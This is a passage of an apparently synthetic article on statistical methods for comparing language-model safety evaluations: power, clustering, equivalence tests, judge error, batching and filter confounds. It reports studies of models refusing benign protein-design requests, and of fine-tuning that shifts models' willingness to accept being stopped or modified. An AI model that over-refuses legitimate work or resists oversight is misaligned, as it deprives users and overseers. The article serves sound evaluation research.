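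GEE does not require the prompt effects to follow a normal distribution, but it doesn't estimate how much the model effect varies from prompt to prompt. Its standard errors also tend to be too small when there are a few dozen clusters or fewer.

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* used GEE to combine results from four models, six languages and five notes. Each original harmful prompt produced about 120 answers, and the estimated correlation between answers from the same prompt was 0.45. For an overall refusal rate, the inflation factor is about 55, so nearly 24,000 answers give only about as much information as 440 independent ones. Comparisons between notes are far more precise than the overall rate, because every prompt appeared with every note and so each prompt's difficulty largely cancels out.

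### When a model never fails

Odds ratios can't be usefully estimated when one side has no failures, or only failures, a problem statisticians call *separation*. If the new model fixes four prompts and introduces no new failures, the conditional odds ratio is 4/0. Standard software keeps raising the estimate because each increase improves the fit, and it may stop at a huge value with an even larger standard error.

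In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models 141 questions about protein design, five times each. The four Claude models refused every benign request to make a protein more stable, so the researchers could not estimate an odds ratio for that type of task. They could still calculate the refusal rate, but its published interval, 94% to 100%, treats the 60 answers as independent, even though they came from only three prompts. If all the answers to a prompt agreed, there would be only three independent results, and the same formula would give 44% to 100%.

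Prompts on which neither model fails cause similar trouble if the analysis estimates a separate intercept for every prompt, because the estimates for those prompts go to minus infinity. This approach also exaggerates the model effect. With one answer from each model per prompt, it squares the odds ratio, so the 400-prompt example would give 9 instead of 3. The random intercept avoids both problems by treating the prompts as draws from one distribution, which keeps the estimate for any single prompt from becoming extreme.

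A random intercept does not help when the estimated model effect is infinite, but a prior does. A normal prior on β₁, centred on zero, makes extreme odds ratios implausible unless the data support them. With four fixes and no new failures, the most plausible odds ratio is about 2.8 if the prior's standard deviation is 1, and about 10 if it is 2.5. The data can't be used to choose between these priors, so an evaluator who uses one should choose it before seeing the results and report how much the conclusion depends on it. The difference between the two rates, here 1 point, is always finite.

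The UK's AI Security Institute developed HiBayES, a framework for fitting Bayesian mixed models to AI evaluations. It accounts for repeated answers to the same question, questions grouped by subject area, and several models answering the same questions. The institute argues that ignoring these groupings can lead evaluators to overestimate or underestimate what a model can do. Arawjo also sees advantages in Bayesian methods for small samples, including the use of prior information. However, Arawjo designed a statistics package around conventional intervals and left a fully Bayesian version for future work.

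### Choosing the unit of analysis

The right clusters depend on the claim. *RefusalBench* also asked whether models from Anthropic refuse more than models from other companies. Weidener and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 12,684 answers from 18 models, four of them from Anthropic, with adjustments for the type of task and the level of biological risk. The odds of refusal were 21.03 times as high for Anthropic's models. The researchers calculated the interval in two ways:

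| Clusters | Odds ratio | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 21.03 | 14.58 to 30.34 | 1 × 10⁻⁵⁹ |
| Models | 21.03 | 5.70 to 77.55 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

Clustering by prompt accounts for uncertainty from the choice of questions but treats the 18 models as fixed. A general claim about a company's models also has to account for the choice of models, so having only 18 models matters much more than the number of answers. Weidener and colleagues accept this and prefer the wider interval. In their mixed model, the variance on the log-odds scale is 2.70 between models and 0.85 between prompts, which supports their choice.

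Even the wider interval is probably too narrow. Eighteen clusters are few for GEE, particularly with only four on one side of the comparison. Those four are closely related, since three are successive versions of Claude Opus. Nearly all the Claude refusals (99.8%) received the same reason code, and the researchers suspect a shared filter may have caused them.

A cruder check is to treat each of the 12 companies behind the 18 models as one unit. Anthropic's models had an average refusal rate of about 79%, second to 95% for the only Moonshot AI model tested. A company picked at random from the 12 would rank first or second one time in six, so a comparison of companies gives p = 0.17 at best. The four Claude models clearly refused more than most of the others on these prompts, but the evidence that other Anthropic models would do the same is much weaker than one might expect from 12,684 answers.

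A comparison between two named versions does not have this problem, because the claim is only about those versions. The units of analysis are then the prompts, or groups of prompts if they are related. The 141 prompts in *RefusalBench* come in sets of three that share a task and differ in the protein involved, so the cautious choice would be to treat them as 47 clusters.

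## How many prompts are needed, and what does "no difference" show?

Before running a comparison, an evaluator can calculate how many prompts it needs to detect a difference of a given size. For an existing prompt set, the same calculation gives the minimum detectable difference, which is the smallest true difference that the test would detect with a stated power, usually 80%.

### The sample-size formula

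The calculation depends on the true difference between the two rates, δ (delta), and the discordance rate, ψ (psi). If the models are equally safe, the measured difference varies around zero with a standard error of √(ψ/n). The chi-square version of McNemar's test gives a significant result when the measured difference is more than 1.96 of these standard errors from zero. If the true difference is δ, the measured one varies around δ instead, with a standard error of √((ψ − δ²)/n). For 80% of results to pass the threshold, δ must lie 0.84 of these standard errors beyond it:

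δ = 1.96 × √(ψ/n) + 0.84 × √((ψ − δ²)/n)

Solving for n gives the number of prompts:

n = [z(α/2) × √ψ + z(β) × √(ψ − δ²)]² / δ²

Here z(α/2) is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z(β) is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.28 for 90%. *The POWER Procedure*, the manual for the SAS statistics package, credits the formula to a 1987 paper by Connor and notes that the formula tends to slightly overestimate the number of prompts needed.

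In the 400-prompt example, the discordance rate was 6% and the difference was 3 points. A developer who expects those values needs (0.480 + 0.205)²/0.0009, or about 520 prompts. If each model answered a separate set of prompts, the developer would need about 1,350 per model. With 400 shared prompts, the power is 69%, so the developer would miss an improvement of this size almost a third of the time.

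| Discordance rate | Prompts to detect 1 point | Prompts to detect 3 points | Prompts to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,570 | – | – |
| 4% | 3,140 | 350 | – |
| 6% | 4,710 | 520 | 190 |
| 10% | 7,850 | 870 | 310 |
| 15% | 11,770 | 1,310 | 470 |

The dashes mark impossible combinations, because two rates can't differ by more than the share of prompts on which the models disagree. The number of prompts needed is roughly proportional to the discordance rate and inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a 1-point difference takes about nine times as many prompts as detecting a 3-point difference.

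Multiplying n by ψ gives the expected number of discordant pairs. The number needed depends almost entirely on how unevenly those pairs split. For 80% power, the test needs about 31 discordant pairs if the true split is three to one, and about 196 if it is three to two.

The formula assumes the chi-square version of the test and unrelated prompts. The continuity-corrected version would need about 585 prompts instead of 520, and the exact version needs a similar number. If the prompts come in clusters, the evaluator multiplies n by the inflation factor. With four phrasings of each request and a correlation of 0.5 between their differences, the factor is 2.5, so the evaluator needs 1,300 prompts instead of 520.

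For an existing set of n prompts with discordance rate ψ, the minimum detectable difference is about 2.8 × √(ψ/n). With 400 prompts and a discordance rate of 6%, it is 3.4 percentage points.

### Estimating the discordance rate in advance

The evaluator has to choose a discordance rate before seeing the results, but the expected failure rates narrow the choice. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, a paper on medical tests, puts the discordance rate between the difference between the two failure rates and the value it would have if the two sets of results were unrelated. For failure rates of 10% and 7%, that range is 3% to 15.6%, and the number of prompts needed ranges from 260 to 1,360.

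A better estimate of the discordance rate comes from earlier data, such as a comparison of the previous two versions on the same set. An evaluator can also run part of the set and count the discordant pairs without looking at which model they favor. Adding prompts until the p-value falls below 0.05 is not valid, because anyone who continues long enough will eventually get a significant result, even if the models do not differ.

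If the evaluator has an estimate of the item-level correlation instead, *Some Practical Considerations and a Crude Formula for Estimating Sample Size* gives the shortcut n = 16pq(1 − r)/d², where p is the average failure rate, q is 1 − p, r is the correlation and d is the difference. For the 400-prompt example, this gives about 515 prompts, very close to the full formula's result.

### Power analysis in language processing

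Psychologists and medical researchers have long used power analysis to plan studies. *NLPStatTest* (2020), which presents a toolkit for comparing language processing systems, described the method as rarely used in that field. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) estimated the power of the field's published comparisons.

In one worked example, a new model is 2 points more accurate than an old one, and the two agree on 90% of items. In simulations with 500 items, McNemar's test detected the difference only about 25% of the time. With 2,000 items it detected the difference nearly 80% of the time, which fits the formula's estimate of 1,960 items.

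Card and colleagues then looked at GLUE, a popular collection of language tests. For three of its test sets, the average claimed improvement was smaller than the minimum detectable difference. On SST-2, which has 1,821 items, the average claimed improvement was 0.57 points and the minimum detectable difference was 1.02 points. They estimated that only 46% of all the improvements they collected came from comparisons with at least 80% power. Those estimates rely on predicted agreement between models, because most of the original papers had not published results for individual items.

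Low power also makes the significant results misleading. In the example with 500 items, a measured difference has to be well above the true 2 points to reach significance, so the significant differences are on average 1.9 times as large as the true one. A few of them favor the less safe model. If a small prompt set shows a large, barely significant safety improvement, a repeat of the evaluation will probably show a smaller one.

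Power should be calculated before the evaluation. Card and colleagues advise against calculating it afterwards from the observed difference, because the result is only another form of the p-value. The 69% above was calculated for a planned evaluation with an assumed 3-point difference, so it adds no evidence about the two models.

### More answers or more prompts?

Miller gives a version of the formula for evaluations that collect several answers per prompt:

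n = (z(α/2) + z(β))² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

ω² (omega squared) is the variance, across prompts, of the true difference between the models. σ_A² and σ_B² are the answer noise of models A and B, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per prompt. Extra answers reduce only the noise terms.

In Miller's example, an evaluation has 198 questions, each model's answer noise is 1/6, and ω² is 1/9. The minimum detectable difference is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 with ten. The 1/9 comes from the arithmetic error described earlier. The correct value is 1/12, which lowers the two figures to about 12.9 and 6.8. Without answer noise, his estimate of the questions needed to detect a 3-point difference also falls, from 969 to about 730. His advice that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions is based on the larger estimate, although real evaluations with noisy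 answers may need more questions than either estimate.

With 198 questions, the minimum detectable difference would stay at 5.7 points even with unlimited answers per question. Once answer noise divided by K is small compared with ω², more answers barely lower the minimum, and only new questions help.

For the 400-prompt example, suppose again that a fifth of the variance of a single difference comes from real variation between prompts. The table shows what it would then take to detect 3 points:

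| Answers per prompt | Prompts | Total answers per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 515 | 515 |
| 5 | 186 | 930 |
| 10 | 144 | 1,440 |
| Unlimited | 103 | – |

Going from one answer per prompt to five reduces the number of prompts needed by 329, but going from five to ten reduces it by only 42. The total number of answers keeps rising, so if new prompts are free, asking each one once is most efficient. Repeating prompts makes sense when they are expensive, as when experts have to write them. If the claim covers only the prompts in the set, the ω² term disappears and every additional answer makes the estimate more precise.

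### A study that measured its own precision

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) illustrates such calculations with real models. Kaplan tested whether fine-tuning (further training) on a narrow topic changes how a model behaves elsewhere. He fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 6,000 medical questions and answers. The share of subtly harmful answers ranged from none to all. Qwen, which can reason before it answers, was tested with reasoning on and off.

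Three sets of probes measured the effects:

- 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, about whether the model would decline to expand its own resources or influence (self-interest).
- 30 questions, also in six paraphrases, about whether it would accept being stopped or modified (oversight).
- 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, without paraphrases.

Another model labelled each reply, and the score was the percentage with the desired behaviour. Kaplan compared versions on the same probes and calculated intervals by resampling whole questions.

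Every version answered every probe twice, which allowed a null test comparing each version with itself. The true difference is zero, so about 5% of the 95% intervals should exclude zero by chance. The intervals excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons on self-interest, 1 of 40 on oversight, and none on harmful requests. These results are reassuring but not precise, since 2 in 40 is compatible with a false-positive rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 17%. The null test also missed error from variation between server sessions. The unmodified Qwen's scores varied by up to 3 points between sessions, and some of the main comparisons used different sessions.

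Kaplan also traced the sources of noise in six self-interest comparisons. Randomness in the models' answers accounted for 73% to 96% of the variance of a single paired difference, and the labelling model accounted for 2% to 16%. The rest, at most 25%, arose because the real difference between versions varied from question to question. A better labelling model would therefore have improved precision very little.

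Kaplan concludes that adding questions is the way to gain precision. This is clearest for large shifts between two versions, where correlation among answers to the same question raised the variance by a factor of up to 3. Where the versions barely differed, the factor was close to 1, and collecting more answers to the existing questions would probably have helped almost as much.

The minimum detectable differences, in percentage points, varied widely:

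| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: 75% harmful training data against none | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: 25% harmful training data against none | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama: fine-tuned on correct advice against unmodified | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

Across all the comparisons Kaplan lists, the smallest reliably detectable shift ranged from 2.5 to 10.8 points on self-interest and from 11.1 to 23.3 points on harmful requests. With reasoning on, Qwen gave the desired self-interest answer about 95% of the time, so its answers varied little and small shifts were detectable. Llama's answers varied more because it gave the desired answer only about 63% of the time. Detecting a 5-point shift on the noisier models would take 50 to 140 self-interest questions instead of 30. The 35 harmful requests were enough to reliably detect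 only a very large change.

### Why a non-significant result does not show equal safety

A non-significant result means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may be equally compatible with a serious one. Suppose an update raises a model's rate of harmful answers by 2 percentage points, and the two versions disagree on 6% of prompts. An evaluation with 400 prompts would give a non-significant result 63% of the time.

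In Kaplan's results, fine-tuning Qwen on correct medical advice alone lowered its refusals of harmful requests from 87.1% to 78.6% with reasoning on. The test used only 35 requests, so a drop of this size could be due to chance. But the same kind of fine-tuning lowered refusals by 31 percentage points on Qwen with reasoning off, and by 19 points on Llama. These larger drops suggest that the smaller one was probably real too.

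Treating non-significance as proof of safety also rewards weak evaluations. A developer who wanted to report "no significant change" could simply use fewer prompts.

### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

To support a claim that two models are about equally safe, the evaluator first has to choose a *margin*, the largest difference that would be acceptable. The null hypothesis of an *equivalence test* is that the true difference is at least as large as the margin, in either direction, rather than that there is no difference. Rejecting that hypothesis is evidence that the difference is smaller than the margin.

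The usual method runs two one-sided tests, one in each direction, at the 5% level. Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin on both sides of zero. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the two tests leave 5% at each end. Kaplan starts from the same interval and reports the smallest margin that would contain it.

A developer who claims that an update made a model no worse doesn't need to rule out that it became safer, so a *non-inferiority test* checks only the harmful direction. The test succeeds if the worst deterioration in the 90% interval is smaller than the margin. An evaluator who wants stronger evidence can use the 95% interval, which tests each side at 2.5%.

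In the 400-prompt example, the new model's rate of harmful answers was 3 points lower, with a standard error of 1.22 points. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors, or 2.0 points, either side, so it covers improvements of 1.0 to 5.0 points. The new model passes a non-inferiority test with any margin, because the whole interval is on the side of improvement. It fails an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points, because the interval includes improvements of more than 2 points.

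The comparison of the second and third versions is a more typical use. The 20 discordant pairs split 11 to 9, and the third version's rate was 0.5 points lower, a difference far from significant. The 90% interval runs from a 2.3-point improvement to a 1.3-point deterioration. The developer can therefore claim that the third version is not worse by 2 points or more, but can't rule out that it is worse by 1 point.

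A significant deterioration can also fall within the margin. Suppose that, out of 10,000 prompts, only the new model fails on 328 and only the old model fails on 272. The p-value is 0.02, so the new model is probably worse. The 90% interval for the deterioration is 0.16 to 0.96 points, so the new model also passes a non-inferiority test with a margin of 1 point. Reporting only one of these results would be misleading.

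Smaller margins require more prompts. If two versions are truly equal, a non-inferiority test needs about 6.2 × ψ / margin² prompts for 80% power, where ψ is the discordance rate. At a discordance rate of 6%, that is about 930 prompts for a margin of 2 points and 3,710 for a margin of 1 point. An equivalence test needs about 1,290 and 5,140 prompts for the same margins, because it has to rule out differences larger than the margin in both directions.

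### Choosing the margin

The evaluator should set the margin by judging how much additional harm would be acceptable given its consequences, because no statistical rule determines it. A 1-percentage-point increase means ten more harmful answers per thousand prompts of the kind tested, which may be tolerable for mild insults but unacceptable for instructions that could help someone build a weapon.

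The margin also has to be reasonable relative to the existing failure rate. Kaplan uses 5 percentage points as a reference. Qwen fine-tuned on correct advice gave the desired self-interest answer 96.6% of the time with reasoning on, so a 5-point drop would more than double its rate of undesired answers, from 3.4% to 8.4%. Kaplan acknowledges that the 5 points were not fixed before the measurements, which matters because an evaluator who has seen the interval can always pick a margin that the model passes.

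Small declines can add up. If ten updates each make the model 0.9 points worse, each could pass a test with a margin of 1 point, yet the final version would be 9 points worse than the original. Comparing each new version with a fixed reference version as well as its predecessor guards against this.

A claim that an update made *nothing* worse is stronger than a claim about the overall rate, and it requires a non-inferiority test for each harm category, each with its own margin. The evaluator doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons, because they can make the claim only if every test passes. But the power to support the claim falls quickly as categories are added. If each of ten independent tests has 90% power, an update that changed nothing would pass all ten only 35% of the time.

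A finding of equivalence also applies only to the conditions tested. With reasoning on, Kaplan's version of Qwen trained on 75% harmful advice scored 1.2 points lower on self-interest than the version trained on correct advice. The 90% interval ran from 2.9 points lower to 0.9 higher, so it would have passed an equivalence test with a margin of 3 points. With reasoning off, it scored 30 points lower than the correct-advice version.

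### Rare harms

When both models almost never fail, too few pairs are discordant for any paired test to detect a difference. For example, if an old model fails on 5 of 1,000 prompts and a new one on 2, the difference can't be significant under any version of McNemar's test.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) estimates the power of eight public prompt sets to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% in unpaired comparisons. Power was 18.7% for HarmBench (400 prompts) and 22.6% for AdvBench (520 prompts). A two-sided test would need about 4,670 prompts per model for 80% power. Pairing could reduce that to about 1,570 if the new model failed only on prompts that the old one also failed.

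The number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the harm rate. Detecting a halving of a 0.1% rate would take at least 15,700 shared prompts. Even if an update eliminated a 0.1% failure rate and introduced no new failures, detecting the change with the exact McNemar's test would take about 7,900 prompts, and the largest of the eight sets has 2,100.

A prompt set that is too small to compare two models may still put an upper bound on how often either fails. As Kaur notes, if a model gives no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. If two models both give no harmful answers to 400 prompts, Newcombe's method gives a 90% interval for the difference between their rates of about 0.7 percentage points either side of zero. That would be strong evidence of similarity for a common failure, but for a harm that occurs once in a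 thousand prompts, one model could still cause it several times as often as the other.

Evaluators can get more information by using prompts that provoke failures more often, such as deliberate attacks. The comparison then measures how well the models resist those attacks. The unit of analysis may also change. Kaur points out that when an expert makes a hundred attempts, adapting each one to the model's earlier answers, all hundred together count as one trial.

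## Can a significant difference be credited to the model?

A significant result on McNemar's test is evidence that two sets of labels differ by more than chance. The labels depend on the model, but also on the system prompt, the sampling settings, any filter around the model, the server and the judge. If one of these other factors differed between the two runs, it could have produced the result by itself. Testing more prompts would only make the misleading difference look more certain.

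### What else can differ between two runs

System prompts alone can move refusal rates by more than the 3 points in the 400-prompt example. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, sent 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt. The models refused 20.8% of the time when the system prompt told them to prioritize refusing unsafe requests, and 15.5% of the time under the other kinds.

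Changing the system prompt affects some models far more than others. Weidener and colleagues tried alternative system prompts on 36 of their protein-design prompts. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Claude models they tested, and by 27 to 87 points for three models from other companies. So even when both models receive the same system prompt, the size of the difference between them may hold only for that prompt.

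Sampling settings include how long a model may reason before it answers. Kaplan's version of Qwen trained on correct advice gave the desired self-interest answer 84% of the time with no reasoning and 97% of the time when allowed up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning. How the tester handles unfinished answers also matters. In his main experiments, Kaplan discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again, and he later found signs that this had hidden some of the change he was measuring.

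Filters are harder to separate from the model. Weidener and colleagues accessed their models in several ways, and counted any answer blocked by a provider's filter as a refusal, without sending it to the judges. On 15 extra prompts that any model should refuse, the Claude models scored 100%, but every refusal came from a filter, so the score doesn't show what the models would have done without it. The researchers therefore attribute Anthropic's high refusal rate to how the models were accessed, not to their weights.

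Whether a filter is a confounder depends on the claim. A customer gets the model and the filter together, so a comparison of two products should include both. But a test of whether new training made a model safer should leave the filter out. An outside evaluator who can't switch it off can at least label blocked answers separately and report how many there were.

The date of access matters because providers can update a model without changing its name. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

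Testing two models under identical conditions removes each condition's average effect from the comparison, but some conditions can still suit one model better than the other. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on computer tasks run through a surrounding program called a harness. The published intervals reflected only the variation between reruns of the same tasks, and they did not overlap for 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard. Once Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and for how well each harness suited each model, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

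### Does the server change the answer?

Servers usually process several requests together in a batch. Batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding then makes the results slightly different. If a model is close to the boundary between refusing and complying, this difference can change its answer, even at temperature zero.

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared each model with itself under different batch conditions. The weights, prompts and temperature stayed the same, so any discordant pair had to come from the serving or the scoring. The protocol also includes capability questions as a control. If batching disturbed all answers equally, safety and capability labels should change equally often.

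The first of the four studies tested three small models, with one to three billion parameters, at batch sizes from 1 to 32. Safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases and capability labels in 0.14%. A reviewer then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. This correction, which depends on one person's judgment, lowers the overall rate to about 0.16%. That is close to the uncorrected rate for capability labels, so much of the apparent gap may have come from scoring errors.

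The second study covered 15 models and found no general tendency for safety labels to change more than capability labels; they changed 0.94 times as often. The rate for individual models ranged from zero to 2.39%. How often batching changed a model's output at all predicted this rate (a correlation of 0.91), but the type of safety training did not.

Across the 15 models, 159 answers changed from compliance to refusal and 81 changed the other way. Treating these changes as independent coin tosses would give a p-value below one in a million, even though the models' weights had not changed. The changes are not actually independent, because the study used the same prompts at several batch sizes. The labels also came from an automatic scorer. Still, the result shows how a small serving effect could produce a highly significant "safety difference" in a large evaluation.

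The third study varied which other requests shared the batch. It found no overall effect, but the smallest effect it could reliably detect was 4.7 percentage points. Of the 31 changes between refusing and complying, 28 were in the unsafe direction. This is hard to reconcile with the null result, because a 28–3 split among independent pairs would be highly significant, but the 31 changes pool three conditions and may include the same prompts more than once. Kadadekar could confirm in only 22.1% of cases that requests had shared a batch. The study makes a large effect unlikely but can't exclude a small one.

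In the fourth study, Kadadekar investigated the cause by rerunning 55 cases from the first study on one type of processor. The standard serving software changed 22 labels. When a setting made the calculation independent of batch size, no labels changed and every answer stayed the same word for word. This is strong evidence that the calculation caused the changes on that system, although the 55 cases were selected for their instability and came from the same three small models.

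Batching has a minor effect on most comparisons. At a rate of 0.16%, it would change less than one label in 400. At 2.39%, the rate for the most fragile model, it would change about ten, compared with 24 discordant pairs in the 400-prompt example. If those changes went equally in both directions, they would reduce power without favoring either model. Kadadekar recommends testing at the batch setting the deployed system will use.

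### When do a judge's errors cancel?

A judge makes two kinds of error: missing harmful answers and flagging safe ones. Let θ be a model's true rate of harmful answers, s the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Then:

measured rate = s × θ + f × (1 − θ)

If s and f are the same for both models, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives:

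measured difference = (s − f) × true difference

If the judge has the same error rates on both models, two equally safe models will have equal measured rates on average, but a real difference will look smaller than it is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge with a 10% miss rate and a 30% false-alarm rate. With such a judge, a true 3-point difference would appear as 1.8 points. The errors also create extra discordant pairs, which lowers power further.

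The cancellation fails if s or f differs between the models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes comparing models as more fragile than scoring one model for this reason. Suppose the old and new models are equally safe, with both giving harmful answers to the same 25 of 400 prompts. Before refusing a request, the old model restates it in detail, which often misleads the judge, while the new model refuses in one sentence.

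| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful answers | 25 | 25 |
| Harmful answers that the judge flags | 22 | 22 |
| Safe answers that the judge wrongly flags | 18 | 6 |
| Measured number of harmful answers | 40 | 28 |

If the judge misses the same three harmful answers from each model and its wrong flags fall on different prompts, the paired table is identical to the one in the 400-prompt example. The difference is still significant, but every discordant pair is a judging error. If the judge had wrongly flagged 12 answers from each model, the measured rates would have been equal.

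Automatic scorers misclassify some styles of refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas rejected rule-based scoring because it does poorly on soft refusals, partial help, and compliance that opens with a safety warning. Weidener and colleagues compared a phrase-matching scorer with their panel of judges on 150 prompts. The two agreed 97.3% of the time, and all four disagreements were hedged refusals that the phrase-matcher missed. If a new model version hedged its refusals where the old one refused flatly, that scorer would count fewer refusals.

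Language models used as judges are also less reliable on some kinds of answers. Gupta and Tanwisuth had a human rater check 105 answers from three leading models. The rater agreed with the automatic label on only 72, and most of the disagreements involved answers that offered a safe alternative. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found judges more reliable on overt harms such as violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. A judge's consistency could also vary with the language and style of the answer.

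Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel when it rates a model before and after a change, as long as those biases stay the same. He cites his null test as direct support. But the null test compares two samples from one model, which share a style, so it can't show whether the judge's errors would stay the same if the style changed. The assumption is safer when comparing a model with a lightly fine-tuned version of it than when comparing models from different companies.

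Evaluators can check a judge against people or other judges. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a second company's model rescored 250 answers, balanced across five models, and a person labelled 185 without seeing the judge's labels. Agreement between the person and the judge was high, but samples of this size mainly measure a judge's overall accuracy. In the example above, the judge wrongly flags 4.8% of the old model's safe answers and 1.6% of the new model's. Detecting that gap with 80% power would require about 470 human-labelled safe answers from each model, more than the evaluation contains.

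It takes less work to have people relabel both answers on the 24 discordant prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. In the example, this would show that all 24 differences were false. Relabeling only these prompts would miss real differences where the judge gave both models the same label, so the evaluator should also check a random sample of those.

### Standard errors that leave out the judge

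The usual standard error treats the judge and the wording of its instructions as fixed. In two applications, one on safety and one on political ideology, Messing found that such standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that account for variation in both. In the safety application, three judges labelled each of 141 answers from four models. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements about particular answers for another 16.7%. The wording of the instructions accounted for less than 0.5% by itself, but differences in its effect between judges added 12.4%.

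These figures are for a single average, and the problem is probably smaller for a paired difference. If one judge labels both models' answers, its overall strictness largely cancels out. The difference can still be biased if the judge is stricter with one model than the other, which Messing acknowledges the analysis doesn't yet capture. The most direct check is to repeat the comparison with two or three judges from different companies and see whether the difference persists.

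### Opposite changes within one difference

Even a real overall improvement may not be an improvement everywhere. Suppose that half of the 400 prompts are about drugs and half about weapons, and that the 18 fixes and 6 new failures fall like this:

| Prompts | Fixes | New failures | Change in the rate of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 about drugs | 18 | 0 | 9 points lower |
| 200 about weapons | 0 | 6 | 3 points higher |
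| All 400 | 18 | 6 | 3 points lower |

The new model is significantly safer overall but significantly worse on weapons (exact p = 0.031). The overall figure also depends on the mix of prompts. With 100 drug prompts and 300 weapons prompts, the same rates of change in each category would give 9 fixes and 9 new failures, and so no overall difference. Evaluators should therefore report each important category separately, with a correction for the number of categories tested.

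Kaplan's preliminary run shows how an average can hide a large change. He compared an unmodified model with a version trained entirely on harmful advice, across seven types of behaviour. The overall score fell by 2.6 points, well within the noise, while the self-interest score fell by about 18 points.

Changes on harmful prompts also need to be read with changes on benign ones. A model may refuse more harmful requests because it recognises them better, or because it has become more willing to refuse anything. Gupta and Tanwisuth separate the two with measures from signal detection theory:

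d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of harmful prompts the model refuses, and F is the share of benign prompts it refuses. The function z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.5% becomes 1.96. A higher d′ means the model's refusals separate harmful from benign prompts better, and a lower c means the model refuses more readily.

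In the 400-prompt example, count every safe answer to a harmful prompt as a refusal, so refusals of harmful prompts rise from 90% to 93%. Suppose that refusals of benign prompts also rise, from 10 of 200 to 14 of 200, or from 5% to 7%. Then d′ hardly moves, from 2.93 to 2.95, while c falls from 0.18 to 0. The test on harmful prompts is significant, but the new model may simply be stricter. (Each d′ has a margin of error of about 0.3, so these data can't prove that its discrimination stayed the same either.)

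A new system prompt could also have caused the difference. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's results, c averaged 0.30 under system prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 under those that stressed answering, and it changed in the same direction in all 13 models. The effects on d′ were smaller and varied in direction. The evidence on the newest models is limited because the three leading commercial ones answered only 28 to 30 requests each.

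Weidener and colleagues found a case where comparing model versions by refusal rate alone would mislead. They subtracted each model's refusal rate on benign prompts from its rate on dual-use prompts, which involve dangerous pathogens or toxins. This difference was 65% smaller for Claude Opus 4.7 than for earlier versions, with no improvement in detecting dual-use prompts.

### Controls that separate the causes

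Testing a model against itself shows how large a difference can arise when the model hasn't changed. The two runs should differ in the same way as the runs being compared. If the old model ran on the developer's server last month and the new one runs through a cloud provider today, the evaluator should also run the old model through the cloud provider today. Any systematic difference between the old model's two runs must come from the access path, the date or the serving conditions. Two samples from a single session can't reveal such a difference, which is why Kaplan's null test missed the drift of up to 3 points between servers.

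Interleaving the runs prevents many such differences. The evaluator sends each prompt to both models at nearly the same time, in random order, so a change in server load or a judge update affects both. Kaplan ran each original model and its fine-tuned versions side by side on one server. Interleaving can't remove a lasting difference, such as a filter the provider applies to only one model, and it is impossible if the provider has withdrawn the old version.

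Blinding means hiding each answer's source from the judge and shuffling the answers. This removes any bias towards a model's name, although the judge may still respond to the model's style. Gupta and Tanwisuth also hid the original request, which stopped the system prompt from influencing the labels but left the judge unable to tell whether some answers were correct.

The same judges should also label both models' outputs. Weidener and colleagues excluded judges made by any company whose models they were testing. Their original panel included an NVIDIA judge, so when they later added an NVIDIA model, they had to use a different panel of two judges. Comparisons between that model and the other 18 therefore reflect differences in both the models and the judges.

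Evaluators should decide on the whole analysis in advance, not just which version of the test to use. They should specify the prompts, settings, judge and main categories, and how to label blocked or hedged answers. Weidener and colleagues specified in advance both the tests they would use to compare three versions of Claude Opus (Cochran's Q, then McNemar's) and what each possible pattern of results would mean. Messing cites research on labelling by language models which found that researchers could reverse the direction of 68% of significant effects by deliberately choosing the model and instructions.

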